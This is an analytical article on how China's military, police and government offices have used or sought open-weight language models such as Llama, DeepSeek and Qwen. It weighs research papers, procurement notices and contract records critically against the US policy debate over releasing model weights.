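# Chinese Military and State Use of DeepSeek, Qwen and Other Domestic Open-Weight Models

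## Open-weight models and the claim that American releases help China's military

Since early 2025, China's armed forces, police departments and government offices have sought or used AI models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. Most of the public records concern DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and fewer concern Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. The armed forces, called the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and their leading research body is the Academy of Military Science.

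These records bear on a dispute that began in Washington before the PLA turned to DeepSeek. In 2024, critics argued that the release of downloadable American models, above all Meta's Llama, gave China's military help it could not get otherwise.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it huge amounts of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and adjusting the weights until it predicts the next token well. The finished weights determine what the model produces for any input, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

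An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. Many people call these models "open source", but Meta's Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because Meta keeps its training data private and restricts what users may do with the model. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or cut a customer off.

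A July 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, found that once a model's weights are public, anyone can alter the model, including by training away its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them. Users can also run the model on their own computers without sharing data with the developer. This matters most to a military, because a model on an isolated network can process secret documents that no army would send to a foreign company's servers. Running a model this way need not take much hardware. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first Llama, reported that the version with 13 billion weights ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI models run.

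Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. In March 2023 a group of university researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA into a chatbot named Vicuna. According to the group's announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), Meta had used about 135,000 GPU-hours to train the original. The fine-tuning took eight GPUs one day, or roughly 190 GPU-hours, and cost around $300.

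Vicuna also illustrates distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Its makers trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, so it learned from a closed model whose weights they never had. Chinese companies can do the same, according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a November 2024 commentary in the American law and policy journal Just Security. Its evidence was that Qwen still identified itself to users as Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had begun blocking access from China partly to prevent such distillation.

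### ChatBIT and the other Llama papers

The best-known case of Chinese military researchers using an American open-weight model became public on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The story described a Chinese paper whose six authors had turned Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science.

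Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wrote that existing language models invent too much to be of direct use in military open-source intelligence, which draws on public material. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online and compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They are a weak test of whether a model invents facts, because an answer can match the reference closely and still get an important fact wrong.

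*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, repeats two of the paper's examples. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described it fully and correctly, while Vicuna described it incorrectly. On a question about how to measure a weapon system's contribution to combat power, the only fault in Vicuna's answer was a lack of detail.

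News coverage worldwide repeated a more impressive figure from the story, that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers had not defined performance. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues compare ChatBIT only with Vicuna, and the figure very probably comes from Vicuna's announcement. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, not GPT-4's. LMSYS itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

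There is also no evidence that anyone put ChatBIT into use. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers had not said whether it was in service. The paper lists strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making as uses to explore in future. Cheung writes that the military researchers considered the model ready for deployment, but they were assessing their own prototype.

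Accounts disagree even about which Llama the team used. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" and date its release to February 2023, but the model Meta released that month was the first LLaMA, as its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) shows. Llama 2 followed in July. (The version of the Reuters story in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), keeps the name but drops the date.) Both generations included a 13-billion-weight model, but Meta trained the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion, according to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) in *Llama 2*. Cheung says that ChatBIT's base came from Llama 2, yet gives it one trillion tokens and cites the February 2023 paper. Zhang and colleagues themselves write "LLaMA-13B", the name and spelling of the first generation. The first LLaMA is therefore much more likely to be the base, although *ChatBIT and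 the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, still named Llama 2 in July 2025.

The version matters because Meta did not intend to release the first LLaMA to everyone. It offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence and approved applicants case by case. Within days the full model was available online to anyone, according to a letter of complaint from two US senators that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

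Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker that the United States has designated as tied to the PLA. The researchers used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy radar from the air. According to Cheung, Llama picked the broad jamming settings, while a second program, which learned by trial and error, made quick adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. In one simulation, the combination raised the researchers' score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent, but this does not establish how well it would work against a real radar.

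Reuters also found a June 2024 paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", in which the model would process large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Cheung lists the tasks as extracting information from reports, summarising incidents and sorting events by type, and names Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as one place studying such methods. In another paper, researchers at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises. This research shows that people in China's defence industry and police wanted to build on Llama and knew how to, but not that any unit relied on it.

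### How Meta and Washington responded

Meta first responded through its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, who told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers". A licence deters only people who fear its enforcement, and Meta cannot see how a downloaded copy is used in Beijing or switch it off.

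Meta's second answer was that the case did not matter. *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a company statement that the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies, or faster. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, added that 100,000 dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the trillions of tokens were used in the original training, which Meta had already done and paid for, and fine-tuning Llama to make Vicuna had taken only 70,000 conversations. On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama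 available to the US military and its contractors, including Lockheed Martin.

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on social media that China's Communist Party was "exploiting U.S. AI applications like Meta's Llama for military use", and that Congress should therefore pass the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". He had introduced the bill in May 2024 to close an apparent gap in export law. The Commerce Department could already stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had no clear authority over the AI systems that run on them. According to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to a Chinese buyer without applying for a licence. The bill would have let the government require a licence and control Americans' work with Chinese AI laboratories.

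The bill, which never became law, did not cover open-weight models as clearly as McCaul's post implied. In May he had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The committee approved it 43 to 3. Yet the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), counts model weights as part of an AI system and contains no exemption for published ones. It covers systems whose abilities pose a serious risk to national security, for instance by making it much easier to build biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. A 13-billion-parameter model from early 2023 would hardly have met that standard, and McCaul used ChatBIT as a warning about stronger models to come.

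That summer, the Commerce Department's advisers had reached the opposite conclusion. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks from open-weight models but not restrict the ones then available.

Just Security published the fullest reply to McCaul. It identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 1, "ancient by AI standards", and argued that using such an old American model was no sign of a threat, because by late 2024 China had numerous models of its own that matched and in some cases surpassed American ones. Some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a widely used comparison. Just Security also said the ENFORCE Act could ban American open-weight releases, and warned that such a ban would leave other countries to build on Chinese models.

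### The argument in premises

Underneath the exchange lies a question of comparison. NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models, other technologies and already published weights pose anyway. Seen from the user's side, the same quantity is the added benefit of a release: what the user gains beyond what the best available alternative already gives. The case against American open releases, as far as it concerns China's military, can then be put like this:

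1. The PLA uses American open-weight models.
2. It has no equally good alternative.
3. Keeping the weights closed would deny it the capability.

Therefore, open release gives China's military help that closed release does not.

The evidence for the first premise goes beyond ChatBIT. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used both open and proprietary models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools.

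The second had support from inside China. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, briefed Premier Li Qiang on the state of the field and described "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", because most Chinese language models were built on Llama, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. If so, many of the apparent alternatives were themselves derived from American models. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from MERICS, a Berlin institute for the study of China, records that even Yi-34B, a Chinese model that led an international ranking of open models in October 2023, was the subject of a dispute over how it had referenced Llama 2's architecture.

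As for the third, a company that keeps its weights can turn Chinese customers away, and a PLA unit that slipped through would still have to send its questions to an American server. It could not install the model on a classified network or retrain it freely on classified files. Distillation only partly gets round these limits, because it copies only some of the model's behaviour and the company can watch for it and block the accounts responsible. Publishing the weights removes all of these obstacles and gives away the original training, the most expensive part of the work. The company cannot undo this later, so on this view the last chance to keep a model from the PLA comes before its release.

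## What procurement records show about military use of DeepSeek and Qwen

The evidence about Llama came mostly from research papers. For DeepSeek and Qwen, there are also procurement notices. The PLA posts many of its unclassified purchase requests on a website where companies can bid for them. A notice is stronger evidence than a paper because the unit that issued it has a task in mind and expects to spend money, but it does not show that soldiers use the model.

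### From proposal to fielded system

Writers on this subject use "adoption" for everything from an idea in a journal to a working weapon. The evidence is easier to judge on a scale that runs from weakest to strongest:

1. In a research paper, the authors propose a use for a model. Sometimes they also build a prototype and test it themselves, as the ChatBIT team did.
2. In a patent application, an inventor claims a method. The inventor need not have built anything, and no buyer need want it.
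3. In a procurement notice, a military unit describes something it wants to buy.
4. With an awarded contract, the unit has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay, but the supplier may deliver late, badly or not at all.
5. In a pilot, a unit tries out a system on a small scale.
6. A fielded system is one that units use routinely in their work.

Nearly all the public evidence on military use of DeepSeek and Qwen consists of papers, patents, notices and contracts.

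### The Reuters investigation

In late October 2025, Reuters published a story based on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records on Chinese military AI, which The Jerusalem Post and the Taipei Times (2025) also ran. The reporters saw a dozen PLA procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen. The story also covered projects with no stated link to either, such as a November 2024 notice for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives.

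The most tangible item was the P60, a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek but did not explain what the model does in the vehicle. Driving at that speed depends on processing camera and other sensor data very quickly, which DeepSeek's language models are not built for, so the model may instead do something like interpret orders or plan missions. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle in press statements, but Reuters mentioned no PLA order for it, so the P60 is evidence of a product on offer rather than a fielded system.

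A patent application from Beihang University, known for military aviation research, describes using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms acting against "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. Reuters noted that a patent does not necessarily describe technology in use.

The most repeated figure comes from Xi'an Technological University, where researchers wrote in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain and forces, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. To finish in 48 hours, the planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds without a break, which is implausible, so the 48 hours is probably a guess and not a measurement. The claim also covers only the system's speed, not the quality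 of its assessments.

In response to the findings, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The procurement notices alone cannot prove willing support, because a PLA unit can use published weights without the company's help or knowledge. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters.

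### How common the DeepSeek notices are

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, reported a larger number, with dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period explicitly calling for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Cheung analysed several hundred notices in all, according to Reuters, which could not verify every one. The two counts probably overlap and should not be added together, because both draw on PLA notices from 2025 and the foundation gave Reuters the study before publication.

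QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article in The Diplomat by the policy analyst Charles Sun, overstates the number when it describes the Jamestown study as covering "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders". Cheung examined hundreds of notices, but only dozens of them named DeepSeek.

Cheung and Lau acknowledge that this is a small part of what the PLA buys. They write that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would make about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 50, about one notice in 90,000 named DeepSeek.

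However, the figure of 25,000 notices a day looks much too high. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, or roughly 400 a day. Datenna's collection may be incomplete, but it would have to be missing more than 98 percent of the notices to explain the difference. Based on Datenna's figures, the share would be about one notice in 1,500.

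Neither fraction is very informative about AI, because most military purchases are unrelated to it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a more useful total. It collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept up that pace in 2025, 50 DeepSeek notices would be about 2 percent of its AI requests.

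Even this depends on what counts as AI. CSET included autonomous vehicles, robotics and data management. Datenna searched for two Chinese keywords meaning "smart" and "intelligent" and found only 1,617 notices in more than five years, or about 145 every six months. The same 50 notices would be about a third of that six-month average. The records are a better guide to which language model PLA units preferred in 2025. Reuters saw 12 notices for DeepSeek and one for Qwen, and Cheung and Lau found that DeepSeek notices became more frequent during the year.

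### What PLA units asked for

Most of the AI requests in CSET's collection had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was trying out prototypes and did not expect every project to succeed. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Their data end in December 2024, but they mention requests for DeepSeek models, so some units were apparently interested before the company became famous worldwide in January 2025.

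Two later publications describe individual notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the previous three years. McFaul and Bresnick wrote the article to support tighter controls on chip exports to China. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory published it on 20 April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss such controls.

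The other is a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Their seven-month investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, but they also examined PLA purchasing records. The Indian news agency IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the notices the chairmen cited. DeepSeek and Qwen appear in these notices, along with Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all from Chinese developers.

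| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models for a military office network, which users could adapt | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparison of images | McFaul and Bresnick |
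| Not given | DeepSeek | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | DeepSeek | A model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for development work on a command information system | IANS |
| May, apparently 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Development of software and AI agents on an internal network | IANS |
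| 2 July, apparently 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July, year uncertain | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also cite a May 2025 request for chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a PLA research laboratory.

The two cyber-range notices may belong to one project. A cyber range is a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computer systems. In both notices, the PLA wanted one that would work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS gives no year for the July notice. Its story is from November 2026, so "July" most naturally means July 2026, sixteen months after the Anhui notice. July 2025 would fit just as well if the notice was a follow-up, since a buyer may post several notices for the same purchase, for instance when it changes the requirements or too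 few companies bid. IANS does not name a unit or a province, which might show whether the notices are related. Because both notices use the same phrases, it is safer to count them as one project until there is evidence of two.

Some of these requests are openly aggressive. A unit that wants a language model to practise "intelligent penetration" is preparing to break into computers, although the range it would use is for training. A model that helps to direct unmanned vehicles could be used close to combat, but the notice does not establish whether DeepSeek would steer them or only turn an officer's typed instructions into commands. Much of the rest is work that a large civilian office or a hospital might also give a language model, such as translating and drafting documents or checking medical records.

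Several notices name more than one model. The medical system could use either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the unit behind the May notice wanted four model families to work offline. This suggests the buyers did not depend on one developer. They needed a capable model they could run on their own machines, and by 2026 they had several Chinese ones to choose from. Qwen appears more often in the 2026 notices than Reuters' count would suggest. That may reflect a change in demand, or only the choice of examples, since the committees did not publish a systematic count.

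McFaul and Bresnick announced a separate study of the PLA's purchases of language models, which may provide a systematic count, but CSET had apparently not released it by the end of November 2026. They write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", which goes further than their evidence, because all their examples are requests. Elsewhere in the same article, they say that the PLA is experimenting with language models, which fits the documents better.

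### Who wins the contracts

An award notice names the supplier, so it is evidence that a project got beyond the request. Two studies seem to contradict each other about which suppliers win PLA contracts. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, concluded that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led its AI procurement.

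The CSET team examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of the fifteen that won the most, eleven were state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions. Counting only contracts with a published value, state-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, companies that reported no state ownership won $100.8 million, and research institutions won $43.4 million.

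Yet the companies without reported state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Their contracts were simply smaller, at about $170,000 on average, against about $747,000 for state-owned companies. Cheung and Lau were counting contracts, and by that measure private companies come first in CSET's data too. (Some of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, as McFaul and colleagues warn.)

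The two studies also cover different years and different goods. CSET's awards all predate 2025 and include drones, robots and simulators, which large state companies have traditionally supplied. Installing DeepSeek suits small firms better. The model is free, so the customer pays for servers, adaptation and support, and Sun argues that the companies able to put these together fastest tend to win. But Sun goes too far in writing that private firms are "doing most of the delivering". State-owned companies received most of the money in CSET's data, and award notices don't show whether the winner delivered anything.

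Cheung and Lau report that Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees in China's coal belt, won one of the PLA's largest contracts in this field. They say its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), were all for AI hardware, so the PLA may mainly have bought servers that can run DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Sun does not identify the bid, and the ban does not prove that the company's DeepSeek work was a sham, but it is a good reason not to treat a signed contract as evidence of a working system.

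### What the records leave out

Reports of actual use are few. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent" and write that some pilots are under way, but the ones they describe are in policing. Their most specific example comes from AVIC, the state aircraft maker. A senior engineer at its Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This is actual use, but by weapons designers rather than the armed forces.

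Mulvenon (2025), an analyst at Pamir Consulting, went further, telling a Senate subcommittee that December that there was "ample open-source evidence" that the PLA was already deploying AI systems throughout its forces, including large language models. In his main points, he mentions one set of command systems, the Integrated Command Platform, but does not name a language model that runs on it or a unit that uses one. He may be right, since his claim covers all military AI and the PLA has worked on image recognition and drones for years, but his claim is not evidence that the PLA has fielded DeepSeek or Qwen.

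CSET's researchers say that procurement requests do not show whether a project produced anything that worked or that the PLA used. The House committees, Reuters, Jamestown and CSET identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices behind *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online, and CSET chose not to cite them individually because of their sensitivity, so outsiders have little chance to check them.

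The lack of a confirmed operation is weak evidence that none has taken place, because public records omit the purchases most likely to lead to one, including classified contracts. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well on a public contract can later win invitation-only work from the PLA, so a successful prototype may disappear from public records just as it becomes important. The House report also has a classified annex. A unit that already owns suitable servers can download DeepSeek or Qwen for free, leaving no purchase to record.

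## Police and government use, and why Chinese buyers choose domestic models

Police departments and government offices have been much more open than the PLA about using DeepSeek, and many announced in early 2025 that they had adopted it. They also had a reason to exaggerate, because adopting DeepSeek let local officials show Beijing that they were carrying out the "AI+ initiative". Premier Li Qiang launched this programme in March 2024 to spread AI through the economy and through "social governance", the Communist Party's term for keeping order and settling disputes.

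### Hotlines, police stations and hospitals

The Jamestown Foundation's April 2025 article *DeepSeek* describes several of these local projects. Liaoning province, in the north-east, connected DeepSeek to its 12345 help hotline. The provincial newspaper reported that complaints now reached the right department more efficiently. The claim is plausible because language models are good at sorting short texts by subject, but the only evidence is local publicity.

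Officers at a Nanchang police station used DeepSeek to look up the law on a family's housing dispute, and said this had "added a touch of warmth" to the community. An ordinary legal database would probably have worked as well. Chengdu's police connected DeepSeek to their data centres, which could matter far more, because a model with access to police records can search and summarise information about particular people. Police elsewhere were still meeting to discuss how to use it.

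A county party secretary in Guangxi told staff to download DeepSeek, and a district official in Shaanxi called adopting AI "not optional but mandatory". Such orders produce downloads whether or not anyone finds a use for the model. The Jamestown Foundation article treats some of the local experiments as attention-seeking that "may be more symbolic than substantive". China's internet regulator had been more cautious, advising government departments and public-safety bodies in September 2024 not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions.

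The PLA has publicised some of its own uses, all of them non-combat. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, summarises a South China Morning Post story about them. The Central Theatre Command, which defends Beijing, said military hospitals had used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors. This is better evidence than a purchase request because the PLA itself reported the use, but it doesn't show how many doctors took the advice. The defence mobilisation office in Nanjing also published a manual on planning emergency evacuations with DeepSeek.

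### Report-writing and surveillance

Cheung and Lau report that police are testing DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the spot. Most of these projects are still pilots. They write that police currently use the model mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That is probably right, but they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before police began adopting DeepSeek. The book can support their point that Chinese policing depends heavily on manpower, but it isn't evidence of how officers use DeepSeek.

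They also write that police are building DeepSeek's "multimodal capabilities" (the ability to process images as well as text) into video surveillance, to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. However, V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous, process only text. Some police systems may use the smaller DeepSeek models that handle images. More likely, other software recognises the faces and vehicles, and DeepSeek summarises the results or turns an officer's question into a search. Cheung and Lau cite a police research journal and a security-industry magazine, and such articles are better evidence that people are interested in these systems than that police use them.

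Chinese police had powerful surveillance software long before DeepSeek. *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025) describes City Brain, which Alibaba deployed in Hangzhou in 2016. The system can alert police to a protest, show them where the nearest police vehicles are and suggest responses. Weber expects DeepSeek to make such systems cheaper and more autonomous, and suggests that AI agents might one day telephone activists after a protest to warn them, or cancel the holiday trip of someone whom the state has ordered to stay in one area. Weber gives no case in which Chinese police have used DeepSeek this way.

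A police force that uses DeepSeek only for paperwork may still improve its surveillance without buying a new surveillance system. Once a model has turned officers' notes into uniform records, other software can search them for a person's name, contacts or movements.

### Why buyers choose Chinese models

Beijing wants what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty", which a Reuters investigation published in The Jerusalem Post describes as reducing dependence on Western technology while strengthening control over critical digital infrastructure. In practice, Chinese state bodies should use AI that foreign governments cannot cut off and foreign companies cannot monitor. DeepSeek also has practical advantages: it runs on closed networks, costs little, works well in Chinese and can run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

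The first reason explains why buyers want an open-weight model but not why they want a Chinese one. The PLA unit that asked for four Chinese model families to run without internet access could also have run Llama offline.

Cost is only a slightly better explanation. CNA's *Intersections* (2025), a digest from an American research organisation, lists low computing cost among the advantages that PLA analysts saw in DeepSeek. Llama's weights are also free, so any saving has to come from running the model, where DeepSeek did have an advantage. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights but use only about 37 billion for any one token, whereas the largest Llama available in early 2025 used all 405 billion. Weber's figure, that DeepSeek is up to fifty times cheaper to operate than OpenAI's o1, compares it with a closed model that the PLA could not have installed.

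Chinese models have an advantage in Chinese. Only 0.13 percent of the text Meta used to train Llama 2 was identifiably Chinese, and Chinese was not among the eight languages Meta officially supported in Llama 3.1. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on English and Chinese text.

Chinese officials also care about the political content of a model's answers. Haver describes a June 2024 article by researchers at China's main police university, who warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Using a Chinese model removes that worry, but analysts who rely on a model that follows the party line may produce less objective intelligence. Running DeepSeek privately does not solve this. In tests described in the Jamestown Foundation article, the model's answers still favoured the party's version of facts after the code that censored them was removed.

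It is hard to separate quality from policy, but the timing helps. Official policy favoured Chinese technology well before 2025, and military researchers used American models anyway. Haver found a June 2024 patent application in which a PLA research institute discussed fine-tuning through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not even an open-weight model. DeepSeek then released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The earliest DeepSeek procurement document that Haver found dates from February, and most came between March and May. (CSET found some interest before that.)

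Policy cannot explain why these buyers preferred DeepSeek to Qwen or GLM, since all three are Chinese. DeepSeek's quality probably explains much of the preference, and its fame explains some of the rest, because the Communist Party promoted the company heavily after January 2025. Most likely, policy steers state buyers towards Chinese products once a good enough one exists, and by early 2025 there was clearly a good enough Chinese language model.

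### Continued demand for Nvidia chips

The same policy of preferring domestic products applies to chips, which are a useful test of this account because American chips are still better. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA notices require domestic technology, and Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its servers mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek for needing so little computing power that these weaker chips are enough.

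Yet PLA units keep requesting American chips. In May 2025, the research laboratory that wanted to run DeepSeek and Qwen requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States had barred from export to China in September 2022. Two months later, another notice was for a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They cannot tell how many of these chips the PLA obtained, but the requests show that some units wanted American chips despite the official preference for Huawei.

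Patents are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Reuters looked at two years of applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of universities known for defence research. It found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. A patent application may describe work on a machine the university bought years earlier, so these figures partly reflect old purchases.

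The May 2025 request also shows how loosely the word "domestic" can be used for a model. It named "DeepSeek-70B", very probably the model DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's output. If so, the laboratory wanted to run a partly American model on American chips.

### What Chinese military authors doubt

Some PLA authors had reservations about language models before DeepSeek became famous. In February 2024 researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in military command could have catastrophic consequences, according to Haver. That August an article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued that a model can only draw on its training data and so cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

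Cheung and Lau found more specific complaints about DeepSeek. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and V3 a better fit. But V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. They also criticised tests for using too few cases. This criticism also applies to the favourable results, because a few trials cannot establish that a model usually picks sensible targets, let alone how often it makes a disastrous choice.

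The comparison of V3 and R1 wrongly describes V3 as the more compact model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, explains that it made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two are the same size. The academy's experts may have meant that R1 is slower and needs more computing for each question, because it writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's smaller models are separate ones that it distilled from R1.

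Some of the praise is just as unreliable. One Chinese paper puts DeepSeek's size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's and concludes that it can run on drones. If this refers to V3 or R1, GPT-4 would have about 5.4 trillion weights, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so that figure is a guess at best. The conclusion about drones does not follow, because at one byte per weight V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold in memory. A drone could carry one of the small distilled models, but test results for V3 or R1 would not apply to that model.

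Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology similarly claimed that DeepSeek uses about 40 percent less energy in training than "GPT-4-class systems" while matching their accuracy. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy, so the comparison has no firm baseline. Training energy also has little bearing on battlefield use, because a drone or command vehicle needs energy only to run the model, which has already been trained.

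Other authors warn that openness itself brings risks of exposed code, tampering and leaks. Some of these concerns are well founded. An adversary can download the same weights and take its time searching for inputs that make the model fail, or publish an altered copy that a careless contractor might install. If a unit fine-tunes the model on secret documents, anyone who steals the new weights may be able to recover some of the documents' contents. Supporters of DeepSeek propose checks on the model's origin, hidden marks for tracing copies and stricter login rules. These would help against tampering and theft, but would not make the model's target assignments less aggressive.

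### Use of a model and help from its developer

None of the uses described so far required DeepSeek's cooperation. Haver describes how a model can reach the military through another company. TRS, a Chinese data firm, used a DeepSeek model to build a tool for analysing public intelligence and reported that its customers included two PLA universities. Haver warns that vendors have an incentive to exaggerate, but even if TRS's account is accurate, DeepSeek may have done nothing except publish the weights. Real support would mean providing more than the weights, such as engineers' time, custom training or access to unpublished models.

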